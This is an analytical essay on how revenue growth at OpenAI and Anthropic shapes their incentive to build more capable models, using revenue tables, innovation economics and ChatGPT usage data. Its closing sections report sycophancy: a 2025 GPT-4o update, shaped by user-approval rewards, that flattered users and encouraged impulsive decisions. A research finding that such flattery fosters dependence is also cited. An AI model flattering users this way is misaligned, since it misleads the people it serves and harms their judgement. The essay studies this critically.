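# How revenue growth changes AI developers' incentive to build more capable systems

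## How revenue can raise or lower the incentive to build more capable AI

Large language models are programs that learn from huge collections of text and then write prose, produce software and carry out other tasks on request. A few companies build the most capable general models, which the industry calls frontier models. The best known of those that do little else are OpenAI, which released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Anthropic sells its Claude models mostly to businesses. Customers subscribe or pay by use. Companies that use the models in their own software connect through an interface called an API and pay for each token, a unit of text about as long as a short word.

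Developers spend money on training, which builds a model, and on inference, which runs it for users and adds a cost with every request. Sales at both companies were small in 2023 and very large by 2026. This growth could raise or lower their incentive to build systems with greater general capability, meaning ability across many kinds of task. A firm with large sales can afford more research, but it also has a product that already sells and customers who need computing power to use it. If revenue speeds up development, the companies have less time to learn how to make each new system safe. Anthropic wrote of "existential risks to society" in the prospectus for its share sale, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*.

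### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

News reports often confuse booked revenue with run rate. Booked revenue is what a company records as earned in a given period under accounting rules, while a run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a year. OpenAI and Anthropic both multiply four weeks of revenue by 13, and Anthropic adds its monthly subscription revenue times 12, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*. When a company is growing quickly, its run rate is far above its sales for the year. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion but booked $4.6 billion that year. Most of its customers pay by use, so no contract guarantees that revenue will continue at the same rate for the next twelve months.

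Anthropic's annual figures in the table come from its prospectus, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). US rules require an audit of the annual accounts in such a filing. The quarterly figures are unaudited and come from the amended prospectus of 2 November, as reported in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The first-quarter figure is the half-year total minus the second-quarter figure.

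OpenAI has filed its papers only confidentially, so the figures in its column are less well sourced. The third-quarter figure comes from one unnamed person cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The 2025 figure is an estimate based on PYMNTS (2026), which put OpenAI's revenue at nearly three dollars for every dollar of Anthropic's. The 2024 figure is the revenue the company expected, as CNBC reported in September of that year. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, gave the 2023 run rate in a January 2026 post. The later run rates come from Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026), Fortune (2026), and aicentral's *Race to a Trillion* (2026), a commentary on investor documents that the *Wall Street Journal* published. Dashes mark missing figures.

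| Period | OpenAI, booked ($bn) | Anthropic, booked ($bn) | OpenAI, run rate ($bn) | Anthropic, run rate ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | 0.04 | 2 | – |
| 2024 | 3.7 (forecast) | 0.39 | 6 | – |
| 2025 | about 13 | 4.59 | 20 (year end) | 9 (year end) |
| Q1 2026 | – | 4.73 | 24 (early April) | 30 (early April) |
| Q2 2026 | 6.7 | 11.56 | – | 47 (May) |
| Q3 2026 | 10 | 16.96 | about 50 (September) | 65 (July) |

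In late September 2026, several outlets put OpenAI's run rate near $70 billion. In October the figure was revised to about $50 billion, and sources gave different explanations for the gap. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by Business Standard, that it arose mainly from an attempt to compare OpenAI directly with Anthropic. Another told CNBC that the higher figure, which CNBC put at $68 billion, counted gross revenue from partnerships, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026). Business Today (2026) attributed the gap to investors, who added the 70% growth OpenAI had mentioned to an August figure of $40 billion, which also gives $68 billion. The corrected figure fits the quarter better, because a $70 billion run rate would mean $5.8 billion in September alone, more than half of what OpenAI booked from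 July to September.

The confusion reflects a real difference in accounting. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell part of their output through the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which bill the customer and keep a share. People who spoke to Albergotti (2026) for *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI’s revenue, but hasn’t yet eclipsed it* said that when a customer buys a dollar's worth of tokens this way, OpenAI counts only the 20 cents it receives as revenue, while Anthropic counts the whole dollar. Anthropic then records the cloud company's share as a sales and marketing expense. American accounting rules permit both methods because Anthropic regards itself as the primary provider of the service, while OpenAI regards Microsoft as the primary provider for sales on Microsoft's cloud. One of Albergotti's sources said OpenAI's run rate in April 2026 would have been up to $8 billion higher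 if it had counted the full amount customers paid, as Anthropic does.

The difference is large because Anthropic sells so much through cloud marketplaces. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reported that they brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, and that the fees it paid to such partners grew by $2.7 billion in a year from almost nothing. Subtracting those fees lowers the half-year's revenue from $16.3 billion to about $13.5 billion. Anthropic would still have been well ahead of OpenAI's $6.7 billion in the second quarter. The comparison for September is less clear. If the $68 billion really was a gross figure, the two companies were about level on Anthropic's method, since Anthropic's third-quarter sales also work out at $68 billion a year. The incentive to build better models depends less on which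 company leads than on how much of each dollar the developer keeps, and headline revenue overstates how much both keep.

### How revenue feeds into research

Revenue can pay for training directly, though until recently it paid for little of it. A spring 2026 analysis, reported in The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*, put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined cash burn at more than $30 billion a year, mostly for training. Anthropic's operations first generated more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, when they brought in $3.9 billion. Its prospectus includes a plan to reinvest revenue in research, staff and computing infrastructure, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026), though almost any growing technology company would state the same intention.

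By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from investors, more than six times its total sales of $21.3 billion since the start of 2023. It still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Anthropic went public in November, and Andrew Moran put the proceeds at $81.3 billion and the company's value after trading opened on the first day at around $2 trillion.

Revenue may have a larger effect on how much other people are willing to invest. Investors treat annualised revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic as the clearest signal of demand for AI, Hürriyet Daily News wrote, and when OpenAI's figure dropped by $20 billion in October, shares of the chipmaker Nvidia and of several companies that rent out computing power fell the same day. But investors also committed large sums when revenue was still very small. Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest as much as $4 billion in Anthropic,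 which had sales of $41 million that year. Those early backers were investing in the prospect of future capability. Revenue has since made that prospect easier to believe, and made falling short of it more damaging. A value of $2 trillion is about thirty times Anthropic's annualised third-quarter sales, so its shareholders need much more growth, which could come from a better model, lower prices or a bigger sales force.

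A better model is also worth more to a company with more revenue, because the return on training grows with use of the model while the cost of training does not. Suppose an improved model leads each customer to give it a tenth more work. A company with a run rate of $5 billion gains $500 million a year, and one with a run rate of $65 billion gains $6.5 billion, for the same training bill. Charging by use strengthens the effect, because spending rises with the work without a new contract. Anthropic earns most of its money this way and calls the arrangement "pay-for-intelligence", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). It also put its net revenue retention at about 900% in September 2026, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. Some surely spent more because Claude had improved, but others had given it to more of their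 staff, and the retention figure does not separate the two.

However, serving customers takes computing power that researchers could use. According to aicentral's reading of the investor documents, inference costs both companies more than half of their revenue. The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* reported older, unconfirmed leaks that OpenAI spent $8.67 billion on inference in the first nine months of 2025, against revenue of at least $4.33 billion. Actual revenue was probably higher, so the ratio of spending to revenue was probably lower than these figures suggest. When chips are scarce, using them for training means losing sales. If a dollar of computing power earns two dollars from customers, a company that uses it for an experiment forgoes two dollars of sales. Chips do seem to have been scarce in 2026. In the third quarter, Anthropic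 took $5.0 billion of computing power on short-term contracts at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts, which a company with spare capacity would be unlikely to do. In any given month, customers and researchers compete for the same machines, but over a year or two revenue eases the conflict by paying for new capacity.

A new model also takes sales from the old one. If a business moves its work from last year's Claude to this year's and buys the same amount at the same price, Anthropic earns no extra revenue.

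Developers do not have to act on this incentive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Fortune in December 2025 that he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data centre. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI. Directors have considerable discretion to favour either side.

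### What economists worked out about incumbents and invention

The point about new models displacing old ones has a long history in economics. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow found that a monopolist gains less from an invention that lowers costs than an inventor who sells into a competitive market does, because the invention partly replaces profit the monopolist already earns. Jean Tirole later named this the replacement effect.

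In a simple hypothetical market, the number of units customers buy is 10 minus the price, and an invention cuts the cost of a unit from 6 to 4.

- A monopolist with the old method does best at a price of 8. It sells 2 units and earns 4. With the new method it charges 7, sells 3 and earns 9, so the invention is worth 5 to it.
- In a competitive market the price starts at 6 and nobody earns a profit. An inventor with the new method charges a hair under 6, sells 4 units and earns 2 on each. To the inventor the same invention is worth 8.

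Arrow assumed that if the monopolist does not invent, nobody else will. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982). They supposed that a rival could get the patent instead and asked which of the two would bid more for it. In the market above, a rival with the new method would charge just under 6, earn 8 and leave the old monopolist with nothing. The monopolist would earn 9 with the patent, so it will pay up to 9 for it, while the rival will pay only up to 8. In Arrow's case, the monopolist still earned 4 without the invention, so it had less to gain from it. The monopolist generally outbids the rival when one firm alone earns more from a market than two competing firms earn between them. Gilbert and Newbery also allowed for a monopolist that buys the patent and never uses it.

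That argument is weaker for language models, for two reasons. First, the timing of research success is uncertain. Jennifer Reinganum showed in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983) that under such uncertainty, if success would give the winner most of the market, the incumbent invests less than the challenger because it keeps earning its existing profit until someone succeeds. Second, training a better model doesn't exclude rivals the way a patent does. OpenAI cannot stop Anthropic from building something as good a few months later. The developer gains a temporary lead, and perhaps the loyalty of customers who would otherwise have tried the competitor.

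Philippe Aghion, Nicholas Bloom, Richard Blundell and colleagues studied a case closer to this in *Competition and Innovation* (2005). In their model, each industry has two firms, which are either level or one step apart. Suppose the leader earns 10 and the follower earns nothing. If competition is soft, level firms earn 4 each, so pulling ahead raises a firm's earnings by 6. If competition is fierce, they earn only 1 each, so pulling ahead raises earnings by 9. Fierce competition therefore gives level firms more reason to innovate, but it gives a follower less, because catching up now earns it 1 instead of 4. As competition increases, innovation first rises and then falls, since under very fierce competition level firms do not stay level for long and most industries end up with a follower that has little incentive to innovate. The economists found this pattern in data on British companies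 from 1973 to 1994, measuring innovation by patents weighted by how often later patents cited them. But when Aamir Hashmi repeated the analysis on American data in 2013, he found a mildly negative relation between competition and innovation.

One assumption in the Aghion model is that a leader can never be more than one step ahead, because the follower copies its previous technology for free as soon as it advances. The leader therefore has no reason to advance again. Copying a frontier AI model takes months and costs money, so leading AI developers do have a reason to keep advancing, but it weakens as copying gets faster.

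Together, the three theories imply that the size of a company's revenue is a poor guide to its incentive to build more capable AI. The incentive depends on what would happen to that revenue if the company didn't improve its systems. Revenue lowers the incentive if it would continue anyway, and raises it if a rival is about to take it.

### A break-even example

A calculation with invented numbers makes this concrete. Suppose, hypothetically, that a new model costs $3 billion to build. The gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, is 50%. The lead time, counted from the model's release to the release of a cheaper model that matches it, is four months. Assume too that the extra sales start on the first day and stop on the last. To pay for itself the model must earn $3 billion of gross profit in four months, which takes $6 billion of revenue in those months,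 or $18 billion at an annual rate:

required annualised revenue = cost ÷ (gross margin × lead time in years) = 3 ÷ (0.5 × ⅓) = 18

The $18 billion has to be additional revenue. Because of Arrow's effect, if customers move $12 billion of existing annual spending from the company's older models to the new one, the new model has to sell at an annual rate of $30 billion to meet the threshold.

Now suppose a rival is about to release something better, and the company would lose $10 billion of annualised revenue, at the same margin, if it did nothing. It should then compare its sales after building the model with those lower sales, rather than with today's. A gain of $8 billion over today's level is now enough, because the company also avoids the $10 billion loss, making a total difference of $18 billion. To an outsider the project would look like a mistake, because a gain of $8 billion a year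 yields only about $1.3 billion of gross profit in four months, and the model cost $3 billion. But the company is at least no worse off than if it had not built the model.

Growth in revenue, unlike growth in cash, gives a developer more revenue to defend. A company with a run rate of $2 billion cannot lose $10 billion in annual revenue, so neither laboratory had a defensive motive of that size in 2023, but both did by the middle of 2026.

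The required revenue depends heavily on lead time. With a one-year lead, the model must add only $6 billion in annualised revenue, but with a two-month lead it must add $36 billion. Margin has a smaller but still substantial effect. A 40% margin, which may be more accurate if inference takes more than half of revenue, raises the requirement from $18 billion to $22.5 billion. If the company is short of chips and the whole $3 billion is computing power that could have served customers, the project's true cost is the $6 billion in sales the company gave up, and the requirement doubles.

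Some of the assumptions make the model look more profitable than it would be, and others make it look less profitable. Sales usually build up over weeks, and if they rose at a constant rate from zero, they would have to reach $36 billion by the end of the fourth month. On the other hand, customers do not all leave on the day a cheaper equivalent appears. Much of what a laboratory learns from one model also goes into the next, so charging the full $3 billion to a single release overstates its cost.

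Revenue growth in 2026 makes $18 billion a plausible sum. Anthropic's run rate rose by $21 billion, from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in early April 2026. That increase counts everything the company sold, including old models to new customers, so it can't all be credited to one release. In 2024, when OpenAI's entire run rate was $6 billion, the same project would have been very hard to justify on four months' sales.

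### Two predictions about demand

Whether a developer can expect to clear such a bar depends on its customers, and there are two views of what they will pay for. One is that customers will keep paying for the most capable models, because each advance in general capability makes it possible to do work that no earlier model could do. The leading developer then expects revenue from the next model too, which gives it a reason to build one. The other view is that most demand stops at a good-enough threshold, a level of capability above which a buyer will not pay more for a given task. For example, once a model can summarise an email properly, a more capable model summarises it no better, so the buyer starts to compare prices.

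Total revenue is not enough to determine whether better models are driving sales, because sales can also grow when more people adopt models that were already good enough. Slower growth is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter of 2026, after rising by more than 140% in the second, and the increase in dollars fell from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported the slowdown from the amended filing. Growth could have slowed because customers already had models that were good enough for them, because chips were in short supply, or because a rival was catching up. OpenAI grew by nearly 50% in the same months, but it had both new models and steep price cuts, so it is hard to separate their effects.

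Buyers' choices between models are more telling evidence. If the frontier view is right, customers should switch to a new top model within weeks, even when the old one is still sold for less, and they should keep paying a premium for the new model after a cheaper one matches it on standard tests. A developer that falls behind should lose business quickly. Customers should also start spending on tasks that nobody gave to a model before. This would be the strongest sign, because that spending cannot come at the expense of older models.

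The threshold view predicts nearly the opposite. Under this view, old and small models will keep their share of use long after better ones arrive. Businesses that switch to a cheap model after testing it on their own work and finding it adequate will not switch back when the next frontier model is released. The frontier's share of spending will fall even as total use rises. An increase in use after a price cut is not, by itself, evidence for either view. It is evidence about the price elasticity of demand (the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent), and buyers can be very responsive to price whether they care a great deal about capability or not at all.

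Anthropic expressed something like the threshold view in its prospectus, warning that customers might spend less, switch to lower-cost models or adopt open-source ones. This is weak evidence, because lawyers use that part of a prospectus to list everything that could conceivably go wrong. The prospectus also describes growth plans in which Claude takes on longer and more complex professional work, which is equally weak evidence for the opposite view.

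The threshold can also rise. A company that once wanted a model to complete a line of code may later want one to write the whole program, and each time its needs grow, it will again want the best model available for a while. Both views could then be right about different buyers, or about the same buyer in different years, and the effect on developers would depend on which kind of buyer spends the most. Even if every customer were satisfied with existing models, a laboratory that uses its own models to do AI research would still gain from a more capable one.

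## ChatGPT: a consumer product whose users mostly do not pay

ChatGPT is a good first test of these predictions because it probably has more users than any other chatbot and anyone can use it for free. OpenAI also sells subscriptions with better models and higher limits. The best known is Plus, which costs $20 a month. If most users wanted the most capable model they could get, a large share would subscribe.

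The weekly user numbers in the table are OpenAI's own, as listed in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). The paying-user figures for 2024 and 2025 are press estimates, and the July 2025 figure covers only the individual Plus and Pro plans, according to Reuters' *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information Reports* (2025). For February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* reports more than 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 9 million business users. The December figure, from Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), combines consumer and business users.

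| Date | Weekly users (millions) | Paying users (millions) | Share who pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 | – | – |
| December 2024 | 300 | 15.5 | 5% |
| July 2025 | 700 | 35 | 5% |
| October 2025 | 800 | – | – |
| February 2026 | 900 | 59 | 7% |
| December 2026 | 1,200 | 100 | 8% |

More than 90% of ChatGPT users pay nothing. The share who pay has risen, and faster than OpenAI expected if the report Reuters carried is right. In 2025 the company projected that 8.5% of weekly users would subscribe by 2030, and the share was already close to that by the end of 2026. The 2026 figure includes business accounts, which the projection may not. Some of the new subscribers also pay less than $20 a month, because in January 2026 OpenAI began selling the Go plan in most of the world, at $8 a month in the United States.

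ChatGPT's weekly users doubled between February and October 2025 and then took about a year to grow by another half. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025 and reached it about seven months late, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). These counts are unaudited and somewhat too high, since a person with two accounts counts twice. OpenAI has also switched between measures. In June 2026 it gave a monthly figure for ChatGPT. Another announcement that year gave a figure of a billion "active users" across all its models, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*.

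Free users affect the incentive to improve models because OpenAI pays for the computing power behind every message they send. Suppose OpenAI gives a billion free users a better model that costs an extra $2 per person a year to run, and one user in 200 likes it enough to subscribe to Plus. The five million new subscribers pay $1.2 billion a year, but the better model costs an extra $2 billion. If OpenAI offers the model only to subscribers and half as many people sign up, it takes in $600 million and avoids most of the extra cost. A company in this position has good reason to build a better model for the minority who pay and one that is cheaper to run for everybody else.

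### What people ask ChatGPT to do

The most detailed evidence on how people use ChatGPT comes from OpenAI. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) studied about 1.1 million conversations on the Free, Plus and Pro plans between May 2024 and June 2025. Six of its seven authors worked at OpenAI. The team took one message at random from each conversation, removed personal details with software, and had a language model categorise the message, using up to ten earlier messages as context. No researcher read the messages. To check the categories, the team ran the same instructions on a public collection of chatbot conversations and compared the results with human judgements.

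The sample leaves out people who said they were under 18, people who weren't logged in, and anyone who had told OpenAI not to train on their chats. It also leaves out business, enterprise and education accounts. The main topics changed a good deal within a year:

| Topic | Share of messages, July 2024 | Share of messages, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice | 29% | 29% |
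| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help, such as programming and mathematics | 12% | 5% |
| Making or analysing images and other media | 2% | 7% |

In about two thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or summarise text they had supplied. Tutoring and teaching made up about 10% of all messages over the whole period, and computer programming 4.2%. Messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later.

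Total messages rose from 451 million a day to 2.6 billion, so a category could grow even as its share fell. Work messages more than tripled. Technical help more than doubled, from roughly 54 million messages a day to 130 million, although its share fell by more than half. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that much programming had moved to tools outside ChatGPT, which their data do not cover.

They did not measure how difficult the requests were, so any estimate of how many need a frontier model is rough. Technical help, at about 5% of messages, is the most likely to need one. Adding all tutoring would bring the total to about 15%, but that surely overstates the need, since much tutoring covers school subjects that models already handled well in 2024. However, a message about a medical symptom, which counts as practical guidance, may be harder than most programming questions. A better model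 can also help with factual questions. OpenAI claimed 62% fewer factual errors when it gave free users a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats*.

People who signed up in any given quarter sent more messages over time. Chatterji and colleagues attribute this to both better models and users gradually finding new uses for existing abilities. The data do not separate the two causes, which matters because only the first would give OpenAI a reason to build a more capable model.

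In Fast Company Middle East's *The era of 'good enough' AI has arrived*, two analysts disagreed about whether consumers need more capable models. Azeem Azhar, who writes the newsletter Exponential View, said that nobody needs a Nobel scientist's intelligence to appeal a parking ticket. Max Weinbach of Creative Strategies replied that nearly everyone would spend $20 a month on a model that almost always gets the answer right the first time. That is hard to believe when most ChatGPT users do not pay. Azhar himself made a stronger argument against the view that good-enough models will satisfy consumers. He said that cheap models create habits that eventually lead people to want things only a frontier model can do. OpenAI seems to be betting on this with dots, personal agents that watch a user's email and calendar and carry out tasks on the web without waiting for a prompt. It introduced them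 in September 2026 and extended them to the $20 plan in December. Such tasks need far more reliability than editing an email, but it is too early to know how many people will pay for the agents.

### The update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it made the model agree with people too readily, a behaviour the industry calls sycophancy. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model praised users, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

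The cause lay partly in how OpenAI trains a model after it has learned from text. OpenAI first shows the model examples of good answers, then gives it prompts, scores its answers, and adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and the weight given to each shapes how the model behaves. In the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

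An invented example shows how changing the weights can have this effect. Someone asks about a bad business plan, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while the flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for 10% of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.76 to 0.63. If approval counts for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64. The flattering answer wins whenever approval counts for more than about 29%, even if nobody at the company wants the model to flatter users.

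OpenAI released the new model after it did well on standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who got the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that people who got the new version in the test were also more likely to come back every day.

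OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The pressure in this case was to increase engagement. Approval and repeat visits help measure whether people enjoy a product, but a model can score well on both without being able to do anything new.

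### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

Until August 2025, ChatGPT subscribers chose from a menu of models with confusing names. On 7 August, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which replaced the menu with a router, software that sends each message either to a fast model or to a slower reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI trained the router partly on signs of what users preferred, including when they switched models themselves. The router gave difficult questions to a more capable model even when users didn't know to ask for one, and it kept OpenAI from using that much computing power on simple questions.

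The launch of GPT-5 went badly. The router failed for part of the first day, which Altman said made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent than it was. Many people were more upset that GPT-4o had disappeared from the menu. They missed its warmth, and some had come to treat it as a friend. Within a day, Altman promised to bring it back for Plus subscribers. BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* reported that OpenAI soon restored other old models too. A week after the launch, the company made GPT-5 friendlier.

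GPT-5 beat GPT-4o on most standard tests, so these users were asking for a less capable model because they liked talking to it. They were vocal but few. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure somewhat understates the model's appeal, since free users could not choose it. Still, old models kept a much smaller share of their users than the threshold view would predict. Most people used whichever model ChatGPT gave them, so OpenAI decides how much capability they get.

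Use of reasoning models is more informative, because it involved a choice. Before the launch, fewer than 1% of free users and 7% of Plus users used one on a given day, Altman wrote on X. With the router, the figures rose to 7% and 24%. *OpenAI now gives all GPT-5 users more reasoning power* (Çelebi, 2025) reported that the company then raised its limits, including the Plus limit for the reasoning model, which went from 200 messages a week to 3,000. Some of the low use before the launch surely came from the confusing menu and the limits. But most paying users still did not use the stronger option on a typical day after OpenAI had made it easy.

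Wired reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had stopped routing free users to reasoning models automatically and had made the fast model their default. Reasoning models cost more to run and take longer to answer. A person familiar with the matter told Wired that the router had hurt the number of daily users, apparently because some people did not want to wait for a better answer. The claim comes from one unnamed source, but it fits what OpenAI did next. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced unlimited text chats for free users on Luna, with a button for questions that need more thought. Plus and Pro subscribers got improvements to a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

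The pressure on OpenAI therefore changed during this episode. It launched GPT-5 to give more people a more capable model, then went back to favouring speed and lower serving costs for users who did not pay. Computing power was tight throughout. In August 2025, Altman told one user that OpenAI did not have enough of it to offer GPT-5 Pro, the top version, on the Plus plan.

### Gemini 3 and the "code red"

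Google's Gemini 3, released on 18 November 2025, beat OpenAI's models on many tests. About two weeks later, the Wall Street Journal and The Information reported that Altman had declared a "code red" in a memo telling staff to concentrate on ChatGPT's speed, reliability, personalisation and range of answers. He encouraged people to move temporarily from other teams and postponed work on advertising and on agents for health and shopping.

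OpenAI had reason to worry about losing users. Muppidi's *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up* reported that Gemini's share of weekly app downloads rose in late November. OpenAI's position was close to the defensive case in the economic theories above, in which a company invests to keep business it already has. But much of Gemini's growth came before Gemini 3. Google released a popular image generator in August, and said its app grew from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. ChatGPT had gained 100 million weekly users in the early spring of 2025, around the time OpenAI released its own new image tool. Consumers seem to respond to new abilities, but making amusing pictures is very different from the long professional tasks on which the laboratories now compete.

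The response involved both capability and engagement. On 11 December, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, a more capable model aimed largely at professional work. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's products, told reporters that the code red had helped with the model but was not the reason for its timing. For ChatGPT itself, the memo focused mostly on engagement. According to a later Wall Street Journal report, Altman wanted "better use of user signals" in training, including the same kind of one-click feedback that had contributed to the trouble in April.

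The New York Times reported an earlier alarm, in October 2025, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A more capable rival makes a company work harder to keep its users, but building a more capable model may not be the easiest way to keep them.

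### Advertising

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, though Altman had earlier called them a last resort. The ads first went to users in the United States on the Free and Go plans, and were labelled and placed below the answers, according to The Keyword's *ChatGPT hits 900 million weekly active users*. By August the ad business was on course for $1 billion a year, as *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) reported. That was about 2.5% of OpenAI's run rate at the time, and about what 4.2 million Plus subscribers would pay. Consumers make up a smaller share of OpenAI's revenue than they once did, and Greg Brockman, its president, said that business customers brought in most of it.

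Advertising changes what a free user is worth to OpenAI:

profit from a free user = messages × (advertising revenue per message − serving cost per message)

Before February 2026, a free user who never subscribed brought in no direct revenue, and each message added to costs. Once ads bring in more than a message costs to answer, each additional message adds to profit. The company can then earn more if people talk to ChatGPT longer or if it answers them with a cheaper model. Greater capability raises profit from these users only if it makes them send more messages or makes each ad more valuable, by enough to cover the extra cost of running the model. It could even reduce profit if ChatGPT solves a problem in one reply that would otherwise have taken five.

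OpenAI recognised this danger and promised in January 2026 that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would not optimise for time spent. In August 2025 it had already said that it cared less about time spent than about whether people had done what they came to do. But when it announced new funding in 2026, it said people spent four times as much total time in ChatGPT as in the next largest AI app, and cited this as evidence of its lead. Citing this measure to investors does not mean that OpenAI trains its models to increase it, but it does give managers a reason to care when time spent falls.

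### Would users switch or pay more?

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed users of seven chatbots in late 2025, recruiting mostly through technology groups on Reddit and through professional networks. The survey drew 388 responses, but most comparisons between products rely on a second wave of 237. Four in five respondents who gave their usage habits used AI daily or almost daily, and many were programmers or students. Such people probably know the alternatives better than most ChatGPT users, so the results may exaggerate how easily the public would switch.

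Among the 170 active users who gave complete answers, 82% had used at least two chatbots in the past six months. They gave ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek almost the same satisfaction scores, between 3.78 and 3.80 out of 5. People who paid for ChatGPT were not significantly more satisfied than those who used it for free. ChatGPT users rated its interface 4.06 out of 5 as a reason for choosing it, and the quality of its answers 3.55. These results fit the threshold view, although a five-point scale is too coarse to pick up small differences. Claude scored higher than ChatGPT on technical tasks, but the gap was not statistically significant.

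Awan and colleagues asked the 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. Thirty said they would keep their plan, 15 would move to a cheaper one, 14 would switch to a competitor and 10 would stop using AI tools. If the last two groups left and the rest paid the higher price, OpenAI would lose 35% of these subscribers and about 18% of the revenue from them. That implies a price elasticity of about −1.4, or about −2.3 if those who would downgrade also stopped paying.

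With so few respondents, the true share who would keep their plan could easily be anywhere from a third to a little over half. People also tend to exaggerate in surveys how strongly they would react to a higher price. OpenAI has never tested a higher price on Plus, which cost $20 when it launched in February 2023 and still cost $20 in December 2026, even though the models behind it improved enormously in that time. The company did add the $200 Pro plan in December 2024, so it evidently believes that a minority will pay much more for better models and higher limits.

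### Agreeableness as a safety problem

If users do not reward a company for a more capable model, it can still compete by making the model more pleasant or harder to stop using, so weak consumer demand for capability should not fully reassure someone who worries about a race to build powerful AI. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot. Flattering models left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet participants rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. A company that follows only its users' preferences will therefore tend to make its models more flattering, which worsens these effects.

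Few users complain about sycophancy. When Awan and colleagues asked people what frustrated them most about chatbots, only 5 of 170 answers mentioned it, compared with 26 about the models refusing requests or filtering content. ChatGPT has so many users that even rare effects involve many people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would have been 1.2 million people at the time.

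After withdrawing the update in April 2025, OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release, even if A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, take its expert testers' impressions more seriously, let some users try new models early and give long-term satisfaction more weight than immediate approval. These measures addressed the failure fairly well, because the company had released the update against the instincts of some of its testers.

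OpenAI reported in its GPT-5 documentation that the sycophancy score on a standard set of conversations had fallen from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the fast version of GPT-5. In a sample of real use, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. OpenAI designed and ran these tests, and it called the real-use results preliminary. The results suggest that a developer can reduce sycophancy considerably when it decides to measure it.

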